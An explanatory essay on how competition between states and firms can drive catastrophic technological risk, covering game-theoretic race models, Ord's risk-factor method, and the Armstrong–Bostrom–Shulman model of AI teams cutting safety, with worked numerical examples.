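# Arms-race dynamics as a driver of catastrophic technological risk

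## What it means to call a race a source of risk

Arms-race dynamics are the pressures that lead rival states or firms to build a dangerous technology sooner, in greater quantity or with less care than they would without a rival. In the usual example, the nuclear build-up of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept adding warheads in part because the other did. Some researchers now apply the idea to engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI), and go further, claiming that competition is itself a source of catastrophic risk. The *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes technology competition between great powers as a "root driver" of catastrophic risk because it leads governments to race for military superiority, grow paranoid about their rivals and build secretive bureaucracies.

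Writing about global catastrophe often starts from a list of dangers, such as the standard one Greaves gives in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, which includes nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI. Such a list doesn't explain why anyone would build these things in a form that could also kill the builders, and rivalry is one possible explanation.

The word "race" covers two situations. In an arms race, each side builds up a capability because a rival is doing so, or because it fears that a rival is, as happened with nuclear warheads in the 1960s. In a technology race, rivals compete to be first to build or deploy something new, rather than to have more of something that already exists. AI companies hurrying to release the next frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at the time) are in a technology race. Being first matters most if the winner might gain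 a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

Real competitions fit these definitions loosely. In a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), panellists said that American AI strategy has to take account of China, but warned against picturing a simple or symmetric race between the two. That caution seems right in general, because two sides can compete hard without having the same goal or starting from the same position.

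### Hazards and what lies behind them

Disaster researchers divide a risk into hazard, vulnerability, exposure and response. The hazard is what can do harm, such as a warhead, a pathogen or an AI system acting outside its limits. Vulnerability means the features of a society or system that make it likely to suffer once the hazard strikes, and exposure means who and what the hazard can reach. The response is what people do about the risk, which can reduce it or add new risks.

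*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes a risk that depends on hazard, vulnerability, exposure and response together. Suppose governments respond to climate change by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. On its own, the spraying doesn't look like a threat to civilisation. Then a nuclear war or a solar flare disables the equipment for a long period, and the warming that the particles were masking arrives quickly. The world has come to rely on the masking (its vulnerability), and the warming reaches everyone who depends on a stable climate (the exposure). An analyst who assessed the hazards one at a time would probably have judged the spraying safe.

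A driver is a condition that raises the risk from several hazards at once, and rivalry is the candidate here. It could work on any of the four parts. Rivals may build more warheads, put them near more people, weaken the bodies that are supposed to watch over them, and refuse to cooperate when something goes wrong. (The detailed sorting of vulnerabilities and exposures is easier to follow with nuclear forces as the case, and comes later.)

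Cremer and Kemp, who wrote from research centres on catastrophic risk in Oxford and Cambridge, think their own field has mostly ignored drivers. They argue that its best-known texts pick a handful of hazards, ask whether each could kill everyone, and treat the technologies behind them as the result of progress that nobody steers. One of their examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture", according to which humanity will in the long run obtain every important basic capability if technological development doesn't stop.

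This assumption looks odd beside the field's own estimates. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of 0 to 0.05% per century for human extinction from natural causes. They contrast this with estimates for existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's potential), which the philosopher Toby Ord puts at 1 in 6 over the coming century and Bostrom puts above 1 in 4. On these estimates, almost all the danger comes from things that people make, yet the usual advice is to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, and seldom to stop making the dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp also find it inconsistent that writers who think it hopeless to halt AI are often quite willing to halt risky experiments on pathogens. They suspect the reason is that advanced AI, unlike enhanced viruses, is part of the future these writers hope for.

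The suspicion is hard to test, and the broader charge is a little too sweeping, since Ord gives part of his book to conditions that make catastrophes more likely. Cremer and Kemp know this, and object more narrowly that he ranks "direct" risks above "indirect" ones, and that a risk tends to be called "direct" when someone can tell a complete-sounding story about how it kills everybody. No one can tell such a story about a driver alone, so it ranks lower even if it accounts for a large share of the danger.

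### Accident, misuse and structure

Analysts used to sort AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend, and misuse, where a person uses a working system to cause harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories describe only the last step before the harm. They proposed also examining the incentives and surroundings that led people to that step, which they called a structural perspective.

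Their main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. This is a safety-performance trade-off, a choice between making a technology safer and making it more powerful or finishing it sooner. Competition was part of the pressure on the engineers, but they also feared for their jobs and wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

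Technology also shapes structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the argument, which historians still dispute, that Europe's railways helped to bring on the First World War, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so a government that only wanted to defend itself had to act like an attacker.

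A risk is structural, rather than the fault of one agent, if changing any single person's or organisation's behaviour would do little to reduce it. For example, if one AI company slows down and a less careful one takes its place, the risk may hardly fall. Reducing it then requires changing the conditions that all the companies face. Legislatures and courts can do that within a country, but no authority stands above countries, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect structural risks to be harder to reduce internationally.

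Calling a race a source of risk can obscure who is to blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The worry applies to races because a reckless competitor would say "our rivals left us no choice" whether or not it was true. An account of the Uber case should include both the pressure on the engineers and the fact that they switched off a brake.

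### Why rivals might race when neither wants to

Game theory gives a compact way to see how incentives could produce a race. Suppose that two rivals, A and B, each choose between holding back and racing. Higher numbers are better, and A's number comes first in each cell. One arrangement of the numbers is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
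| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Mutual racing here is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint isn't one, because either side could go from 3 to 4 by racing while the other held back.

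A small change in the numbers turns this into an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to be restrained. Perhaps both have come to think the technology so dangerous that winning a race to it is worse than having no race:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now there are two Nash equilibria. If both hold back, neither gains by racing, and if both race, neither gains by stopping alone. Which one they reach depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better only when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 1 + 2*p* from holding back and 2 + 2*p* from racing, so racing pays exactly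 1 more whatever the value of *p*.

Much of the practical disagreement about races is over which table is closer to the truth. In the assurance game, verification (ways for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it) may be enough to end the race, because it raises *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, verification alone has no effect, and the parties would also need penalties or rewards large enough to change the payoffs.

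The payoff for being left behind also matters. Race models represent it with enmity, a measure of how bad a rival's success is for you, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as disaster). If lower enmity raises the payoff for being left behind in the prisoner's dilemma from 1 to 2.5, racing is no longer the best reply to a rival who races. One side may still race, but the other then does better by not racing.

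States rarely know which game they are in, and the steps one takes for its own safety can make others feel less safe and arm in turn. This is called the security dilemma. A government may build missile defences only to survive an attack, but its neighbour sees a state that could soon strike without fear of retaliation. In terms of the assurance game, each defensive step lowers the other side's *p*, and two states that both prefer restraint can end up in a race. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a version for computer networks. If AI strengthens attackers more than defenders, each state has more reason to break into the other's networks early, before it knows whether it needs to. The process can also reinforce itself. Project Ploughshares (2025), a Canadian peace research group, treats great-power competition as both a cause and a consequence of new military technology.

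Some races are dangerous because one side's haste can hurt everybody, while that side weighs only its own share of the damage against its whole gain from winning. By contrast, two soft-drink companies can be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma over advertising, but the worst result is too much advertising. Formal models of risky races build on this difference, and their results depend on who is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, distinguishes the competitor ahead (the leader) from the one behind (the laggard), and finds conditions under which the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up.

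### Does competition choose what gets built?

The games concern a single choice, but Dafoe has also proposed a theory about the long run, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. Societies compete through war and trade. Those that adopt a technology with a strong strategic advantage grow at the expense of the others, which either copy it or lose ground. As in natural selection, nobody has to plan the result. Over enough time, competition narrows the set of technologies that a society can refuse without losing ground, and a technology that confers a large advantage will almost certainly get built.

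Cremer and Kemp treat this as a more sophisticated version of the idea that technology advances by itself, and they doubt it. People used glass and steam engines for ceremonial purposes for centuries before using them practically. When industrialisation began, water power was still more dependable than steam engines burning coal, and wasted less energy. Owners still switched to steam because they could put the engines in towns, where many people were desperate for work.

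The steam engine is only a partial counterexample. It shows that the better machine doesn't always win, but competition may well have favoured steam for reasons other than its technical merits. The mill owners who moved to town wanted cheap labour, which gave them an advantage over other mill owners.

Weather modification is a stronger case. The United States used it during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of such techniques and, according to Cremer and Kemp, seems to have curtailed further research. An adaptationist can reply that changing the weather never gave anyone much of an advantage, so states lost little by giving it up. That may be right, but adaptationists then need a way to tell a large advantage from a small one before anyone sees whether states gave it up.

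*No True Scotland* goes further back, to premodern societies whose technology took surprisingly different paths. It concludes that more paths were open than we tend to assume, but grants that readers may doubt how far such cases bear on the modern era. That doubt is fair, because an isolated society could ignore a useful invention for centuries, while a state with satellites overhead can't. The adaptationist claim is most believable for close rivals with good information about each other.

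### Putting a number on a driver

Ord offers a way to say how much a driver matters. In chapter 6 of *The Precipice* (2020) he calls such conditions risk factors. To find what one contributes, he takes the probability of catastrophe with the factor at its present level and subtracts the probability with the factor at the lowest level it could reach. With invented numbers: suppose that the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 10% with rivalry between great powers as it stands, and 4% if that rivalry were as mild as it could be. Then

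10% − 4% = 6 percentage points,

and those 6 points are what rivalry contributes. The 4% would remain even if the great powers got on as well as they ever could.

Rivalry could also get worse, so Ord separately compares the risk under the worst possible rivalry with the risk at the present level. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% now and would be 15% at worst, keeping relations from deteriorating would avoid a 5-percentage-point increase.

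You also can't add up the contributions of different drivers. Suppose the risk is 10% with both the present rivalry and weak oversight, 4% without the rivalry, and 3% without the weak oversight. The two drivers then contribute 6 and 7 percentage points. These add up to 13, more than the total risk, because removing either driver would prevent many of the same disasters. For a similar reason, you can't simply add a risk from rivalry to a risk from AI. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes, Ord allows for AI builders whose goals are "winning wars or maximising profits", so his figure for AI may already include some of the risk from rivalry.

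The actual numbers are much harder to estimate. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a contest in criticising influential texts, praises the idea of risk factors but doubts the book's probabilities. The four point out that unprecedented events leave no track record to check forecasts against, and say they know of no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. They disagreed about whether unreliable numbers are better than none.

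Ord's subtraction makes the claim about races precise but doesn't show that it is true, and even whether rivalry raises or lowers risk is open to argument. Founders Pledge traces seven effects of great-power technology competition, in three groups: a higher risk of war, a higher risk of accidents, and the spread of dangerous technologies. It expects most of these effects to raise catastrophic risk, but is very uncertain about their size and, in some cases, about whether they raise or lower it. Rivalry may also reduce some risks, because frightened governments pay for vaccines and early-warning systems.

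### What would count as evidence

The simplest objection to calling a race a source of risk is that a race can cause harm only through some hazard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats competitive deployment as one of several pathways to catastrophe, alongside misaligned systems, harmful use and organisational failure. It breaks a pathway into steps: a dangerous process starts, has real effects, spreads, escapes every attempt to stop it, and leaves no way to recover. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence that companies are hurrying supports at most the early ones.

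This is a good objection to careless versions of the claim, but it has less force where rivalry changes the hazard itself. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord recalls that he had kept his estimate for nuclear war low partly because there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. By then he thought a new arms race was likely, and that arsenals would rise, "perhaps a long way". Rivals building larger arsenals could create the pathway to extinction that was missing when he wrote the book.

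Someone can also accept that AI is dangerous but think the main danger comes from something other than the race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before anyone has artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities.

A harder problem is that competition can explain almost anything after the fact. An analyst can attribute a state's decision to build a weapon to pressure from its rivals, or its decision not to build one to fear of provoking them. A claim about a race is worth testing only if it specifies, preferably before the outcome is known, who the rival is and what the builder would have done without it.

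Some dangers have little to do with rivalry. Manufacturers adopted the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer because the chemicals were neither poisonous nor flammable, and nobody yet knew what they did in the upper atmosphere. Ord counts gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more deadly or more transmissible, among the sources of extreme pandemics that worry him most, and he describes the scientists as well-meaning. They may compete for grants and publications, but no enemy is forcing them to do the research. Ignorance and overconfidence can create a hazard without a race, which is why the invented 4% above isn't zero.

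Records from the time would support the claim that racing causes risk if they showed people citing a rival as their reason for skipping a precaution. Comparisons would be stronger evidence. For example, a laboratory might take less care as a competitor closes in and more once the competitor drops out, or similar technologies might have worse safety records where more developers compete. Experiments can assign rivals to some people and not to others, but only with small stakes. The claim would be weaker if monopolies were just as careless, if weapons programmes kept their pace after the rival that justified them had gone, or if firms in fierce competition used safety to win customers. Restraint that lasts through years of hostility is evidence against the strong claim that racing is unavoidable, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that rivalry makes restraint harder.

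Comparisons can also mislead, because powerful technologies attract rivals and are dangerous anyway, so rivalry and danger will occur together even if neither causes the other. In the Uber case, investigators had records and learned why the engineers switched off the brake. But without a comparison, nobody can say whether the same team, with no competitors and a secure budget, would have put up with a car that kept stopping for no reason.

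## How competition makes each rival take more risk: the basic model

In a game where rivals can only hold back or race, they can end up with a result that neither wanted. But developers of a dangerous technology mostly choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version in *AI and Society*, 2016) models that choice. The paper calls its subject an AI arms race, though it is really a technology race. Later researchers have extended the model or argued with it, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats its basic mechanism, competitors investing too little in safety, as familiar.

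### The rules

In the model, *n* teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, meaning the talent, money and other resources that let it work quickly. Each team's capability is drawn independently at random between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

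A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of *e* = 0.4, meaning a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster.

The quantity *μ* measures how much capability can vary between teams, relative to the one point of score a team loses by going from no precautions to complete ones. If *μ* is 1.5, the strongest possible team can take every precaution and still beat the weakest possible team by half a point, even if the weakest team takes none. If *μ* is 0.1, capability hardly matters, and a team wins mainly by taking more risk than the others.

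### When no team knows how strong it is

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and a win by an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *se*. The cut therefore brings an expected gain of ε*se*/*μ*.

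The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work by ε. That costs it ε/*n*. In a Nash equilibrium the gain and the cost must be equal, so

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

Safety can't go above 1, so the teams take complete precautions whenever *μ* is at least *en*. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

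With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, the formula gives a safety level of 0.75. The teams don't stay at 1 because each can gain by cutting its safety. If both take complete precautions, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.94, its chance of winning rises to about 54% and its expected payoff to about 0.507. The other team can make the same calculation, and Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the other. The ratchet stops at 0.75, where the added risk of disaster from a further cut would offset the better chance of winning. Each team still wins half the time, but the 25% risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff to 0.375.

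### When each team knows its own strength

In the private-information case, a team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With two teams, a team with capability *x* would win anyway with probability *x*/*μ*, and it risks losing that chance by cutting safety. A weak team seldom wins, so it has little to lose by being careless.

The gain from a cut depends on how tightly the rivals' scores bunch together. Stronger teams spend some of their advantage on safety, so scores differ by less than capabilities do. If safety rises by *k* for each point of capability, scores rise by only 1 − *k*, and a small cut in safety overtakes more rivals than it would if everyone were equally careful. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives *se* = *x*(1 − *k*). Since *s* = *kx*, this means that *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). The general result for *n* teams is

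*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

The strongest team always wins, and the overall risk is an average over how strong that winner might be. When *μ* is less than *en* − *e* + 1, this comes to

1 − *μn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

When *μ* is larger than *en* − *e* + 1, the probability of disaster is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ). Disasters then come from races in which even the best team is weak.

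### When everyone knows everyone's strength

With public information, the top team doesn't have to guess, and needs only enough speed to make overtaking unattractive to the second team. Call the gap between their capabilities Δ. To win, the second team has to choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the top team's safety, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the top team win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore leaves the top team alone as long as

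*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The top team chooses the highest level of care that doesn't give a rival reason to challenge it, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap Δ is larger than *e*.

For example, let the gap be 0.2 and enmity 0.5. The top team chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2, but it already gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing, so it has no reason to try. If the top team chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing. A close rival therefore makes the top team choose a low safety level, however capable the top team is.

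Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the contest, and get the same rule back as luck disappears. They also work out the second team's safety, which is 1 − *e* times the top team's. At an enmity of 1, the second team takes no precautions at all, since losing to a rival is already as bad as a disaster. (Human players who fell behind also chose the unsafe option more often in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).)

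To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over the possible gaps. If *μ* is less than *e*, the risk is

1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

Here *μ*/(*n* + 1) is the average gap, and dividing it by *e* gives the average safety. If *μ* is larger than *e*, some gaps are bigger than the top team needs, and the excess adds no safety, so a correction of (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) must be added to the risk.

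### The numbers

These are the risks of disaster when *μ* is 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In the top row, the risk doubles once the teams learn their own capability. At an enmity of 1, a team that knows its capability is *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/*n*, while a team that doesn't know its capability chooses *μ*/*n*. Since *x* is never more than *μ*, knowing its capability makes every team less careful except the strongest possible one, which chooses the same safety level either way.

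Learning about the rivals as well adds only 2 percentage points to the risk. At an enmity of 1, the private and public formulas give the same risk whenever *μ* is 1 or less. They differ at *μ* = 1.5 only because the capability gap sometimes exceeds 1, while safety is capped at 1. The difference becomes large as *μ* grows. For two teams with *μ* = 10, the risk is about 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information. Public information is riskier because a disaster can then happen whenever the two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. With private information, both must be weak, which is rare when capability varies widely.

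Going from two teams to five raises the risk in all three columns. With no information, the gain from cutting safety stays the same, but each team would otherwise win only a fifth of the time instead of half, so it has less to lose. With public information, the average gap between the top two teams shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. With private information, each team takes less care, but the best of five is usually stronger than the best of two. At higher values of *μ*, the second effect can outweigh the first, so the risk falls. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

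Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely if they know nothing about capabilities, because *μ* is then larger than *en*. It also makes public information safer than private information. With public information, the top team's safety doubles for any given gap in capability, and the gap is large enough for complete precautions in 44% of races. With private information, each team's safety rises by a third. The rise is smaller because, although rivals care less about winning, they also use more of their capability for safety, which brings their scores closer together. A small cut in safety then does more to improve a team's chance of winning. This effect can be strong enough that, as enmity approaches zero, the formulas give a risk that approaches zero with public information but about 15% with private information.

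In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Once teams know their own capability, though, learning about their rivals' can reduce the danger. The abstract therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Armstrong and colleagues accept this in the body of the paper. They suggest sharing knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it private when capability matters a lot or enmity is high, but they warn that secrecy can destroy the trust needed for an agreement.

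Besides information, the model has three other levers: enmity, the number of teams and the reward for taking risks, which falls as *μ* rises. Armstrong and colleagues propose joint projects to reduce enmity and mergers to reduce the number of teams. They are less hopeful about the reward for taking risks, because the technology largely determines it, although research could favour approaches in which carelessness gains little. (How far governments and companies can use these levers is a matter for the discussion of how races stop.)

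### One prize, chosen for once and for all

The model assumes that there is a single prize and that the race ends when someone wins it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, question both assumptions. AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and being first may not be worth much, since a later company can learn from the leader's research and has a clearer idea of the market and the rules. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release products too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also hold back so that rivals do the experimenting. A firm that would rather go second has no reason to cut safety to go first.

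A prize that the winner partly shares is easier to include in the model, because sharing has the same effect as lowering enmity. Bova and colleagues add a rule that the winner gives away a fixed share of its profits. If every team pledges half, and regards the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.625. For two teams with public information and *μ* = 1.5, this would lower the risk of disaster from 52% to about 36%.

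The assumption that teams choose only once is more troubling. A team fixes its safety level at the start and can't become more careful when the danger gets close, though real developers might. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes this criticism of static models and lets two firms change speed at any time. In its model, perpetual racing can be the only equilibrium when the risk is low, but it is not an equilibrium when the risk is high enough. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can also wait to learn how to make a technology safer before they deploy it. A model with one choice can't show whether fear would slow the teams down later, so its percentages are best read as results for a race in which teams can't change their safety level after the start.

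### Who the enemies are, and how bad a disaster is

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity towards every other, and mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement. With public information, the *e* in Δ/*e* would then be the second team's enmity, because the formula comes from that team's temptation to overtake. A leader that would be content to see its rival win must still cut safety if the rival hates losing. The challenger that forces the largest cut in safety might not be the second team. Suppose the second team is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a third is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1. The leader could take complete precautions against the second team alone, but the third limits its safety level to 0.4.

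Enmity is also awkward because it depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a team values winning at 10 points, a rival's success at 4 and a disaster at 0. Compared with winning, losing to the rival leaves the team 6 points worse off and a disaster leaves it 10 points worse off, so *e* is 0.6. If a disaster is worth −50 instead, it leaves the team 60 points worse off, and *e* is only 0.1. For five teams with no information and *μ* = 1.5, that change lowers the risk from 50% to zero. Teams that fully believed a disaster would be enormous would therefore be very careful.

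*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It also assumes that safety testing slows a developer down, but the shared harm from a catastrophe cancels out when each player compares moving first with letting the other move first, so the players race however large the catastrophe would be. Much depends on whether developers think their own precautions reduce the danger. A worse disaster gives a team more reason to be careful if it believes that working more slowly can make its AI safe, but a team that expects roughly the same danger whoever wins may as well try to win.

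Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also can't opt out of the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms may race even when the expected value of building the technology is negative. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part (reported in UChicago Harris, 2026). Their model also supports the claim that more competitors raise the risk, but through a different mechanism. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when there are more firms, more of the total goes into speed. In a small enough market, however, giving each firm more resources can make the outcome both safer and faster, so greater safety doesn't always require giving up speed.

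### Customers, courts and regulators

In the model, nobody outside the race can reward or punish a team. Askell and colleagues note that this omits customers who avoid unsafe products, courts that make companies pay for harm, and regulators. All three could make carelessness expensive even for a company that wins. But customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex AI system, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

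Economists don't agree on how competition affects these incentives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. Accidents cost the businesses money, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive all the benefit. By contrast, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that up-front spending on safety will fall as competition increases, because each firm sells less and so gains less from the investment.

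Tsoy studies everyday failures such as toxic output or bad legal advice and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so the result offers only limited reassurance about them. A travel agency that loses customers after its chatbot gives a bad answer has time to fix it. A company can't learn from its customers' reaction if the disaster ends the market, and the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence when the company would be gone too.

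### If safety also helps a team win

The results depend most on the assumption that each gain in safety slows a team by an equal amount. Suppose instead that safer systems attract some customers or break down less often, so that a team recovers half of the lost speed and its score is *c* − *s*/2. Doubling all the scores doesn't change who wins, and it gives 2*c* − *s*, which is the original model with *μ* twice as large. So with *μ* = 1.5, the teams behave as if it were 3. At an enmity of 1, the risk with two teams is then 0% with no information, 15% with private information and 30% with public information. With five teams, the risks are 40%, 50% and 54%. These are all lower than before, but more teams and higher enmity still raise the risk, and the danger from close rivals remains.

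If safety precautions do not slow a team down, or if they make it faster, every team takes complete precautions and there is no race to the bottom. The number of teams, their enmity and their information then make no difference to the result.

The most realistic case is probably that safety helps a team up to a point and then slows it down. Customers don't want a product that fails in front of them, but few will pay for months of testing against a rare failure they have never seen. Suppose the turning point is a safety level of 0.5. With no information and an enmity of 1, five teams would now stop cutting at 0.5 instead of 0.3, so their risk would be 50% rather than 70%. Two teams would stay at 0.75, with the same 25% risk. A regulator that enforced a minimum level of 0.5 would get the same result. The teams would still compete by cutting precautions above that minimum, and these are more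 likely to be precautions against rare catastrophes than against everyday faults.

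## How closeness, information and safer technology change the danger of a race

In later models, rivals can learn as they go, leave a dangerous technology alone for a while, or win by luck. Some of the basic model's conclusions no longer hold there, including the claim that a close rival makes a race more dangerous.

### A laggard with a chance of winning

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology, at a pace that depends partly on luck. At any point, each can deploy a version of the technology or wait to understand it better. The newest version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning, but also carries the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state that has learned more can instead choose a less powerful version that it understands well enough to use fairly safely.

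Some invented numbers show why a laggard might not wait. Suppose a disaster would cost it 100 points and losing the race would cost it 80, so enmity is 0.8. If it waits, it expects to lose nine times in ten, at an average cost of 72 points. It can already build a crude version that wins outright half the time and causes a disaster 10% of the time. Otherwise nothing happens, and the laggard is back where it started. Deploying the crude version costs it, on average,

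0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 72 = 38.8 points.

That is far less than 72, so it deploys, even though it knows that more research would make the technology safer.

A close race can be safer than a race with a clear leader. Suppose the laggard catches up and would now win half the time by waiting, which reduces its expected loss from waiting to 40 points. It has also learned to build a safer version that is as powerful as the crude one, with a 50% chance of winning and a 1% risk of disaster. Deploying that version has an expected loss of 1 + 0.49 × 40 = 20.6 points. Its newest version wins 60% of the time but has a 10% risk of disaster, so its expected loss is 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 points. The state therefore chooses the safer version. Its attempts caused one disaster for every five victories when it was behind, and now they cause one for every fifty.

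With low enmity and the other numbers unchanged, the result is reversed. If defeat means a loss of only 10 points, the laggard waits, because it expects to lose 9 points by waiting and 13.6 by deploying the crude version. Once it has caught up, it deploys the safer version, because its expected loss is 3.45 points from deploying and 5 from waiting. Catching up therefore creates a small risk. A laggard whose crude version almost never works also waits, however much it hates losing. With a 1% chance of victory, it expects to lose more by deploying than by waiting, even at an enmity of 1.

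These calculations hold the rival's behaviour fixed, but the leader will react too. If it expects a reckless laggard to deploy soon, it has a reason to deploy early, because winning ends the race before the laggard can cause a disaster.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard may actually use its crude version of the technology. The basic model doesn't include this danger because its second team never wins when capabilities are public, so that team's recklessness is a threat it never carries out. A third country might decide to help the laggard catch up, but a laggard with no chance of winning becomes dangerous as it gets closer, so help that stopped halfway could leave everyone worse off. Reducing enmity is safer because it makes each of these gambles less attractive.

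### Safer versions that add danger

Research that makes a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster, because people may respond by using a more dangerous version, an effect called risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals have left the riskiest technologies unused, risk compensation can offset part of the benefit of making those technologies safer, or outweigh it.

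Making a powerful technology safer can increase a state's risk of disaster, because the state may then choose to use it. Suppose a state uses a version with a 3% risk of disaster and a 50% chance of winning, while a more powerful version has a 20% risk of disaster and a 65% chance of winning. If a disaster counts as 100 points of harm, then with enmity at 0.5, losing counts as 50. The expected harm is 3 + 0.47 × 50 = 26.5 points for the current version and 20 + 0.15 × 50 = 27.5 for the powerful one, so the state keeps the current version. If researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 8%, its expected harm falls to 8 + 0.27 × 50 = 21.5 points. The state adopts it, and its risk of disaster rises from 3% to 8%.

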